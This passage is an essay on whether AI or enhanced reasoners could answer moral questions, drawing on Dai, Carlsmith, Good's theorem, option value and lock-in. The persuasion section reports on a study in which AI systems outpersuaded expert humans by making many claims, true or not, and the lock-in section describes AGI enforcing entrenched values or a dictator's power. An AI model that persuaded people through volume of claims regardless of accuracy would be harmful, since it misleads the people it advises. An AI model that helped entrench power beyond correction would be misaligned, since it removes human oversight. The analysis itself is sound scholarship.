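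Bostrom's suggestion is more hopeful than McGinn's idea that people lack the concepts some problems require, because a mind that can barely do something may need only a modest improvement to do it well. Enhanced humans or AI systems might have that improvement.

Better reasoners would make fewer factual mistakes, and presumably their verdicts on two trolley cases wouldn't depend on which they considered first. If Millgram is right that philosophers have to solve all their problems together, better reasoners could search through many more combinations of answers. But intelligence can't remove a disagreement in which nobody has made a mistake. Street's coherent Caligula already reasons perfectly, so more intelligence would make him better at hurting people without changing what he values.

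The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. First, philosophy doesn't require a laboratory, so a fast reasoner might make fast progress in it. Second, people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars beyond the visible universe still exist. They evolved this ability without anyone aiming for it, so developers who do aim for it should be able to reproduce it. Third, if there were vast numbers of capable AI systems, people could use them to design better AI philosophers.

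The comparison with distant stars is weaker for ethics. People believe in those stars because nearby things don't vanish when they go out of sight, which everyone has tested many times. Nobody has a comparable test of whether it is good to add happy people to the world. Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI systems trained on human writing to share human intuitions, including that pointless pain is bad. Those intuitions would give the systems a starting point, but their agreement with us would not be independent evidence, because they would have learned the intuitions from us.

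### Dai's account of philosophy

Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, thinks a more basic problem is that nobody can explain what people are doing when they do philosophy well, so nobody could tell whether a new kind of reasoner was doing it well. He wants more work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and whether and how its methods lead to truth.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy in several overlapping ways. It is how people approach confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. It is also how they extend their ideas to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who wonders whether insects deserve moral concern can notice that her usual judgments may not apply, and stop to think. Philosophy may also be a way of solving any problem, though a very slow one.

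Dai thinks philosophy is so slow that people should use it to find faster methods of answering questions. They did this when they worked out how science should proceed, instead of arguing about each fact of nature separately, and again when they developed logic for mathematics. This gives some hope that philosophers could find a faster method for philosophy itself.

Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its answers. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right. Suppose such a machine has to find out whether any odd number is perfect, which means equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. It displays "no" while it tests odd numbers one by one, and switches to "yes" if it finds a perfect one. The display will end up right either way, but someone who sees "no" after a billion years still can't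 tell whether it will change. Similarly, philosophers might eventually reach the right answer and never know that they had.

An obvious way to get a faster philosopher is to train an AI system to imitate human ones. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose arguments, evaluate them, and change as a result, which affects how they later do both. A system might learn from examples how to evaluate arguments, but it would have few examples of original ideas, and nobody can record the changes because they happen inside people's heads.

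A system trained on the philosophers of Aristotle's Athens might have predicted their verdicts almost perfectly, including Aristotle's defense of slavery, without predicting that later people would reject slavery. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested building many models, testing them on human reasoning outside their training data, and trusting them more if they kept agreeing as they improved. Models built in Athens could have passed that test. Dai replied that models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would test because nobody yet knew they existed.

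Dai is no more confident in human beings. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July, Dai (2026) says that people have no workable moral theory, fall for flattery and plausible arguments, and don't realise how bad they are at philosophy. He doubts that more time to think would be enough to fix this, or that AI systems could safely do the thinking for people this flawed. His main hope is that humanity, which has "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" over a very long time, might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop it. One commenter doesn't find this progress mysterious, and adds to the economic explanations for it the claim that video has made it more rewarding to be seen behaving well.

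Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked about conflicts within a single person, who can want something without enjoying it, or enjoy it without approving of it afterwards. Players may choose a video game for its graphics, keep playing because it is fun, and later remember it for the story. The commenter asked whether more reflection could settle which of these matters most to how good the game is. Dai thinks it "very plausible (but far from certain)" that enough competent reflection could eventually answer such questions.

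The philosopher Toby Ord sympathised with much of Dai's essay, but wasn't sure how to make the claim "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful. If nobody knows what good philosophical reasoning is, it is hard to measure how far people fall short of it. Still, people can fall short by their own standards, as philosophers do when their verdicts on two cases depend on which case they consider first. Testing an AI for such order effects could show that it is bad at philosophy, but an AI that passed could still be wrong.

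### Whether philosophy needs a method of its own

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai supposes. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out his view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. On this view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. If he is right, AI systems that speed up the other sciences should speed up philosophy too.

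Dai answers that people understand the methods of mathematics and science far more explicitly than those of philosophy. Mathematicians can write down their axioms and define what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from observations. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts data, gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, and eliminates programs whose predictions fail. No computer could carry out the whole procedure, but it defines ideal learning fairly exactly. Dai challenges anyone who calls philosophy a science to produce something similar for philosophy.

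Williamson's supporters could reply that scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone wrote down such a rule. But those scientists could correct their mistakes through experiments. An engineer who believed that two and two make five would soon build a bridge that collapsed, whereas someone with terrible moral beliefs may succeed at everything they try. This difference matters more for ethics than whether philosophy counts as a science.

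In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. One commenter answered that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that building a company would clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking in isolation. The commenter added that acting in the world had clarified their own values. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever answered this way. Running a company might well teach people what they want, but its profits can't show whether Narveson or Pummer is right about adding one more happy person to the world.

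### Checking a proof and checking a moral argument

In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, if an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a simple program can check every step. Mathematicians can therefore accept many AI-produced results without trusting the systems, though they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

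A program could check Ng's theorem about population and confirm that no theory meets all four of its conditions. But if an AI system then recommended giving up mere addition and keeping the other three conditions, the program couldn't check that recommendation, because it doesn't follow from axioms that everyone accepts.

Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics, where a proof usually settles a debate within a few rounds. A philosophical argument succeeds only if there is a good reply to every objection, to every objection to that reply, and so on. Checking such an argument is like checking that a chess move is the best available. You have to consider the opponent's possible answers, your answers to those, and so on, which is about as hard as finding the move yourself.

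A commenter on Dai's 2026 essay used factoring to argue that people can be wrong about their values even after reflecting in the way they think best. In the example, you spend a century factoring a huge number and find only the factors 2 and 7. Someone then suggests another factor, and you confirm it by division. If they next hypnotised you into believing that the number was 2 times 2, division would show that it wasn't. Another commenter objected that a number's factors don't depend on what anyone does, but on a broadly Humean view of value there is no answer apart from the result of reflection. On that view, no check like division can distinguish insight from hypnosis.

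Moral philosophy is also harder to check than other subjects in which experiments are difficult. For example, we can't yet grade a forecast about 2050, but we can grade the same forecaster's predictions about next year. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. We can observe which moral views people come to agree on, but not whether those views are right.

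### Testing an AI philosopher

There is little evidence so far about how well AI systems do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students and professionals. That is one person's impression, and models change quickly. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. But an assistant can be very useful for finding objections without being able to tell which side is right.

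Bentham's Bulldog proposes to improve AI philosophers in stages. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, which would grade the next generation, and so on. If several separate lines of systems reached the same conclusion, that would be a reason to trust it.

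This works only if every generation passes on sound standards. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the standards would survive twenty generations only about 36% of the time. Grading for skill also leaves some disputes unresolved. Someone who thinks that Singer and Kamm reason equally well still has to decide which of them is right about distance. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian.

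Carl Shulman has suggested building AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Researchers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about ethics. This should eliminate ways of reasoning that do badly in every field. But skill in other fields may not carry over to ethics. Aristotle excelled at logic and biology, yet he defended slavery. Two systems that differed only in how much moral weight they gave to distance would do equally well at chemistry, so the tests couldn't distinguish between them.

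Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates what an AI system can do from what it is disposed to do. He expects advanced systems to be capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will reason that way. A system could predict exactly how people would extend their idea of honesty to a strange new case and still act on a different idea of honesty.

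He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy because ethics may have no objectively correct method, and he accepts that people might disagree about which human version of philosophy they want. He suggests training systems on excellent examples, studying their internal workings, and letting them look for reflective equilibrium in a safe setting to see what views they reach.

Carlsmith and Dai disagree about how much people need to understand first. Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and can use early, safe AI systems to help with later steps. But if people are as easy to mislead as Dai believes, they may not be able to tell good help from bad.

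### Why a persuasive adviser need not be right

People who can't check a moral argument may rely on whether it convinces them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give strong reasons to be wary of that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

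| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
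| AI systems | Instructions to give information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuader could win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

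Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were true. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

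The conversations changed people's actions as well as their opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group's, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Participants may have found flaws in the arguments or forgotten them. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect, which matters for anyone who plans to consult an AI adviser for years.

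The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, so the experiments don't show that AI systems could have persuaded people equally well of the opposite. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI systems persuaded some people to adopt conspiracy theories and others to give them up. Participants could also have looked up the factual claims afterwards, while someone listening to an argument about whether to add happy people to the world would have much less to look up.

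An honest adviser could still influence people's answers without meaning to. Carlsmith imagines a system that can predict how a person's answer will change with the wording of a question. Philosophers' choices about the disease that threatened 800 people also varied with wording. The system can't solve the problem by asking the person which wording is fair, because it would have to word that question too.

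### When the advice is excellent

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would come to agree even with an adviser who reasoned superbly and never manipulated anyone. In their essay for Forethought, they imagine each person using AI to run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, from different starting points and with different methods. If all of one person's simulations led to Pummer's view, she would have good reason to adopt it. If they split evenly, her values would be under-defined in Gloor's sense. Another person's simulations might all lead to Narveson's view, even if neither person had made a factual or logical mistake.

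Many people might never ask such an open question, because they would rather have advice that takes their present outlook for granted. Even excellent advice of this kind could push the views of an environmentalist and a religious believer further apart, because their advisers would remove the inconsistencies that had left room for compromise. People could also choose among advisers with different training and personalities, much as they now choose newspapers.

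Others might hear the advice and ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good overall confusing or senseless, assume it wouldn't change their minds, or see their more reflective selves as undesirably alien. Someone who cares only about himself could accept all his adviser's moral conclusions and still ask for advice on getting richer.

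Greater wealth might at least make it easier to act on good advice. In a world millions of times richer, people could satisfy their own wants and have almost everything left over for doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably increase the share of resources people spend on others, but they doubt the increase would be enough. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Some desires, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit, so people who have them would never have a surplus to give away.

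## What is lost by acting irreversibly before the answers are in

Nobody knows yet whether better reasoners would agree about what is valuable, or whether anyone would take their advice. People who make an irreversible choice, such as redesigning human minds, lose the chance to use what they would have learned by waiting. Economists worked out how to measure that kind of loss when they studied whether to develop wild land.

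### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Fisher (1997) gives a simple version with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Land developed in the first period stays developed, but people can still develop preserved land in the second. They learn how valuable the land will be, preserved or developed, only when the second period begins.

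The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it at first and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Someone who must settle the matter today will clear it, because preserving it for good is worth only 190 on average. Someone who can wait to find out will preserve it for now, because keeping it if it turns out to be valuable and clearing it if it doesn't is worth 230 on average.

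Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Here the chance to choose later adds 40 to the value of leaving the forest standing for now, raising it from 190 to 230. If *P* is the value of preserving the land in the second period and *D* is the value of developing it then, Fisher's formula is

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The result is never negative, because choosing the better use in each case can't do worse on average than choosing one use for every case. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the formula compares only averages.

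Option value exists only if people will learn something and can still act on it. As the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Option value can also be small. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests described in the chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that option value favoured more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

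### An example with two plans

Suppose a society must choose between two irreversible plans for the distant future. The Bliss plan turns people into beings in constant, undifferentiated bliss. The Projects plan keeps them much as they are, with long lives and the means to do what they want. The society thinks the Projects plan has a 60% chance of being right and the Bliss plan a 40% chance. The right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one 10.

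If the society acts now, it should choose the Projects plan, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 on average. Suppose it could reflect first, and reflection would identify the right plan 90% of the time, whichever plan that is. Following the verdict would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 on average. If there is a probability *r* that a catastrophe worth 0 happens in the meantime, waiting is worth 91 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 64 as long as *r* is below about 30%.

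| Chance that reflection identifies the right plan | Value of waiting, without a catastrophe | Gain over acting now | Risk of catastrophe at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 73 | 9 | 12% |
| 80% | 82 | 18 | 22% |
| 90% | 91 | 27 | 30% |
| 100% | 100 | 36 | 36% |

The society gains nothing from reflection that is right 60% of the time, even though that is better than a coin toss. If reflection favoured the Bliss plan, the plan's chance of being right would rise only from 40% to 50%, so the society would have no reason to change its mind.

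The society also has to know how reliable its reflection is. If it believes reflection is right 90% of the time, it will follow the verdict. But if a bias that everyone shares makes reflection right only 40% of the time, following the verdict is worth 46, and the society would have done better to act at once. It might never find this out, since ethics has no independent check that would reveal such a bias.

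The gain from waiting also depends on how bad the wrong plan is. If the wrong plan were worth 90, acting now would be worth 96 and waiting would be worth 99, so a 4% risk of catastrophe would make waiting the worse choice. Someone who thinks that many futures would be nearly as good as the best one should therefore care much less about waiting than MacAskill and Moorhouse do.

Finally, the example measures the value of both plans on one scale, but philosophers have no agreed way to compare what is at stake under different moral theories. A hedonist might say that the Bliss plan would be worth a million on that scale if hedonism is true, in which case even a small chance of hedonism would be enough to favor the plan.

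### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

The proof resembles the argument about the forest. Suppose reflection will favour either the Projects plan or the Bliss plan. A society that ignores the verdict has to choose the same plan whatever the verdict is. One that listens can still do that, but it can also choose a different plan for each verdict. Listening therefore can't have a lower expected value, and it has a higher one if the verdict might improve the choice.

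*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" without restrictions. It holds only if the information is free and getting it doesn't change how well each act would turn out. For example, a country that openly reconsidered whether a province was worth defending might tempt a neighbour to invade, and could end up worse off for having thought about it.

Good also assumed that people have exact probabilities and preferences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his theorem doesn't carry over to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, given plausible theories of how they should decide. This is a serious limitation, because somebody torn between bliss and projects may not have a degree of belief as exact as 60%. However, Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to people who learn something without becoming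 sure of it, as people usually do when they hear a philosophical argument.

Good's theorem also requires that a person will carry out the plans she makes now for each thing she might learn. In Carlsmith's example, an altruist knows that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. She plans to keep giving to charity whatever the novel says, but she wouldn't after reading it. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to read it.

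### Extending the theorem to values

Good's theorem concerns uncertainty about the world. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar theorem for uncertainty about one's own values. They describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. Each thinks they must split it or fight over it, so one person's gain looks like the other's loss. Then the arborist and the baker consider what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both do better if each takes the part they want than if they cut the orange in half.

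London and Mohseni call this kind of thinking refinement. A person distinguishes two versions of an option that she has considered only roughly. Suppose she rates the Bliss plan at 50 without having asked whether people would keep their memories. After thinking about it, she may rate the version with memories at 70 and the version without them at 30. Her original rating was an average of the two, but now she can choose the better one.

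The theorem applies to the option that she currently rates highest, and it makes three assumptions:

1. **No expected change.** Her present rating of the option equals the average rating that she expects to give it after refining it.
2. **Something to learn.** She thinks there is some chance that the two versions will differ in value.
3. **No cost.** Refining the option takes nothing away from her.

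If all three hold, refining before she acts has a strictly higher expected value than acting at once. To see why, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give the two versions, and let *q* be the chance that she would have ended up with the first version if she had never told them apart. Then the better version is worth at least as much as the mixture:

max(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≥ *q* *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂

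The left side is larger whenever the versions differ, and they can differ under the second assumption. The right side averages to her present rating under the first assumption. So she gains on average if she can choose which version she gets.

Refinement can sometimes remove a conflict between values that have no common measure. London and Mohseni give the example of someone who can't decide how much honesty to give up for compassion. If she thinks about different ways of telling the truth, she may find one that is both kinder and more honest than anything she had considered. She then needn't weigh the two values against each other. Berlin could reply that this only helps when such an option exists, and London and Mohseni agree that refinement may leave the conflict as it was.

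They also prove that if each round of reflection brings the same loss and the expected gains keep shrinking, a person should continue until the next round's loss would exceed its expected gain. With expected gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a loss of 3 per round, she should stop after two rounds, so the theorem does not support reflecting forever.

### Whether the theorem covers reflection that corrupts

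The first assumption excludes corruption that a person can foresee. The altruist expects the novel to lower her rating of giving to charity, so her present rating doesn't equal the one she expects to have later, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

But the assumption allows corruption in a direction she can't predict. Suppose that by her present values both versions of the Bliss plan are worth 50. A hypnotist will toss a coin to decide which version he makes her rate at 70 and which at 30. Her expected rating of each version is still 50, and her ratings of the two will differ, so she satisfies the assumptions. The theorem implies that being hypnotised raises the expected value of her choice from 50 to 70. But by her present values, whichever version she chooses is worth 50. The apparent gain comes from scoring her choice by the values she has afterwards.

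London and Mohseni would say that this isn't refinement. They intend their model to cover people who specify more precisely what they already care about, and they exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences. That restriction is reasonable, but a person then has to know which kind of change she is undergoing before she can rely on the theorem. It would not have helped Carlsmith, who couldn't tell whether galaxy Joe had refined his values or lost them.

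### How lock-in could happen

The loss of option value is greatest when a choice is permanent. Lock-in happens when a set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that later people can't change it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, in which many different values might win out among powerful people before a certain time, but only a few still could afterwards. This would include a thoughtful society that had finished reflecting and was unlikely to change its mind, so lock-in isn't always a mistake.

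They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible for lock-in to last millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes several ways lock-in could happen. Some would give people more control over the future, and others would remove the disruptions that have upset past attempts at lock-in.

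AGI could let a government make its constitution permanent. Without AGI, the government has to rely on judges and soldiers, who eventually die and whose successors may read the constitution differently. With AGI, it could build a system whose goal was to enforce the constitution, put that system in charge of the army and police, and store copies in many places. If the system's goals might have shifted as it learned, the government could run an original copy to check. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that digital error correction could preserve the stored goals almost perfectly, and that a majority vote among many copies could cancel out random drift. An institution that still feared losing its values could also stop people from doing philosophy, so values that would not survive reflection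 could last because nobody was able to reflect on them.

MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind onto computers, live indefinitely, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Ageing may do less to limit dictators' time in power than this suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years. But those dictators depended on other people's loyalty, which Stalin wouldn't need if his copies held those posts.

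Children don't simply inherit their parents' values, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on this, just as Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die. People who build AI systems will be able to choose what those systems want, and parents may one day be able to do the same with children. A dictator could then design subjects who loved him, and wouldn't need to spy on them. A well-meaning society could do similar damage by designing children to hold the moral views it was proudest of. If the Athenians of Aristotle's day had had this power, they might have produced descendants who never questioned slavery.

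People may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind. Others could give themselves a desire to obey a particular teacher and a desire to keep that desire. Social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make changes like these to prove their loyalty.

Inventions have often upset established values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A technologically mature society, one that had already invented nearly everything, would have no more surprises of this kind. It could also forecast floods, epidemics and its leaders' errors much better than anyone can now.

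Competition between countries is another source of change, and that competition would be much weaker under a world government or a single dominant country. Rulers have often used their power to eliminate rival values. In 1209, Pope Innocent III's crusade began against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

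Even if power stays divided, borders could become permanent if defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems. Whoever claimed them first could then keep them indefinitely, so the rule for allocating them, whether by auction or first come, first served, would have lasting effects. In the past, attackers eventually overcame new defences such as castles and trenches, but they might not if there were no weapons left to invent.

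Leaders could lock in their power gradually. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. It depends on their hold on power becoming safer at each stage. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, they have only a 35% chance of keeping it through ten stages, and they will eventually lose it. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

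### How likely lock-in is

The obvious reason to doubt that lock-in is possible is that almost nothing in history has lasted. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He thinks the main causes of change, including death, invention and conquest, could all end. His reply answers the claim that lock-in is impossible, but the analogy doesn't show that change is slowing down.

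MacAskill's best example of lasting values is the US Constitution. The liberal values the founders wrote into it have survived in recognisable form, and gained power, for about 250 years. He thinks they might last far longer if the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AGI enforces. But the original Constitution also protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment in 1865. The Constitution has lasted partly because people could change it. If the founders had been able to enforce their original text with AGI, they might have locked in slavery along with trial by jury.

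Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and they leave open whether anyone would choose it. Perhaps few people would build an institution they couldn't later change. They consider the technical case strong for storing values and fending off attackers, but weaker for keeping an AI system's goals fixed while it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else a person knows, and if AGI is similar, new experiences might occasionally change its goals. Someone would also have to work out how to give AGI the intended goals in the first place. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued on his blog Cold Takes that this may be the most important century in history, describes an earlier treatment of lock-in there as "pretty hand-wavy".

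Convergence could also prevent some kinds of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that if moral realism is true, institutions that kept doing philosophy might all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they began with. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values permanently.

If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly become locked in eventually. A yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. A long reflection of ten thousand years would therefore need to keep the yearly chance of accidental lock-in much lower than one in a thousand. This argument doesn't show that lock-in will come soon, and the yearly chance could fall if people took precautions.

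MacAskill thinks lock-in is reasonably likely within our lifetimes, though he isn't confident. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That is a lot for one century, even if most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. But the estimate is his personal judgment on a subject where nobody has a track record.

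### Whether later decision-makers will care

In Arrow and Fisher's model, whoever decides in the second period wants the best result and uses what they have learned. Keeping a choice open is only valuable if the people who eventually make it care about getting it right, and those who decide humanity's future after a long delay may not. This is the main objection to relying on option value.

In the example of the two plans, suppose that later decision-makers follow the conclusion reached by reflection if they care about being right, and otherwise do something worth 10. Even if reflection is right 90% of the time and there is no risk of catastrophe, waiting beats acting now only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that they will care. At exactly two-thirds, waiting is worth ⅔ × 91 + ⅓ × 10 = 64, the same as acting now.

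A dictator could decide to reflect carefully or give up power. MacAskill thinks this is less likely than in an open society, because a dictator doesn't have to justify his moral views to anyone or listen to opposing ones. He also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Gloor likewise worries about futures in which compassionate people never get control. Keeping the future open does little good in those cases, because the people in charge wouldn't use the opportunity.

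Supporters of waiting can reply that the people who would act now may be no better than their successors. If an indifferent government will make an irreversible choice, it hardly matters whether it does so today or in a hundred years, and by then a better government may have replaced it. The objection therefore favours acting now only if today's decision-makers care more than their successors will.

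Nearly everyone with power will think this is true of them. MacAskill observes that leaving values open can look reckless to anyone who already holds some, because a liberal doesn't want to risk a fascist takeover and a fascist doesn't want to risk liberal democracy. If each side acts on that reasoning, they will race to lock in their own values, and whoever wins will have given up the chance to find out whether they were wrong. So the objection is a good reason to worry about who will decide later, but it is dangerous for anybody to use it to justify deciding everything now.

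### What a mistake is without moral truths

The argument so far assumes that one of the plans is right. Realists can take that literally. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that anti-realists can instead think of the correct moral view as "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". A mistake is then a choice that a person would reject after reflecting well.

Some irreversible choices would be mistakes on almost any view. For example, people might turn themselves into machines they believed would be blissfully happy, but the machines might feel nothing. This would be the same kind of error as Alfred's love for his robot puppy, on a much larger scale.

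If a person's idealized values are definite, the example of the two plans still applies. The 60% is now her estimate of the chance that she would favour the Projects plan after ideal reflection, and she can lose as much as a realist can by acting too soon.

But her values may be under-defined, in Gloor's sense, in which case neither plan is the right one for her. Perfect reflection seemed worth 36 more than acting now, but that gain depended on there being a right answer. She might still prefer to wait so she can choose with a full understanding of both plans.

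People's values may also be definite but different. Suppose that after ideal reflection 60% of people would favour the Projects plan and 40% the Bliss plan, and that each person rates their own group's plan at 100 and the other at 10. If the majority carries out the Projects plan, the average rating is 64, the same as the value of acting now in the original example. More reflection can't raise it to 91 here, because no one is unsure which plan they prefer. The minority would lose even though no one had made a mistake. Only a different plan that gave each group most of what it wanted could do better, like the one the arborist and the baker found for their orange. If the majority acts irreversibly before anyone has looked for such a plan, both groups lose the chance of finding it.

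## Proposals to keep the choice open, and the case against waiting

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity avoid irreversible mistakes about value by holding a long reflection first. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, describes moral progress as unfinished. Many of the harshest injustices between people are in the past, but even the most progressive countries still have much progress to make, and the meat industry inflicts injustices on billions of animals. If people settled other planets now, they might take mistakes like these with them.

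### What Ord and MacAskill proposed

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. First people reach existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its potential is low and stays low. Then they reflect, and finally they act on their conclusions.

The first phase is very demanding because even very low yearly risks add up, as *what is existential security* points out. Ten thousand years of reflection would carry a total risk of only 1% if the yearly risk were about one in a million. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, or about one in 550 a year. In the example of the Bliss and Projects plans, waiting was no longer worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe reached 30%, even if reflection was right 90% of the time. At one in 550 a year, the total risk would reach 30% in just under two centuries.

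In the interviews that MichaelA collects, MacAskill adds that people would begin with far better technology and understanding of the world, and might already have dealt with problems such as poverty. Perhaps ten billion of them would then debate what is valuable. Ord has suggested spending centuries or more on this, and MacAskill much longer. MacAskill compares this reflection to thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

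MacAskill would postpone settling other star systems and anything else that might fix the course of the future, such as redesigning human biology. Science and ordinary life would go on. He would encourage changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence and empathy. AI systems could offer arguments and even create new moral experiences, but people would make the judgments themselves, or hand them over very gradually. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

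### Hanson's worry that it would never end

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan is spectacularly bad because irreversible change is so common. Many small choices that push in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Rebuilding cities around cars might be an example. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic requires governments to control a few exceptional dangers, but preventing all of these gradual changes for centuries would require them to control nearly everything. Hanson says such control would deserve to be called "world government".

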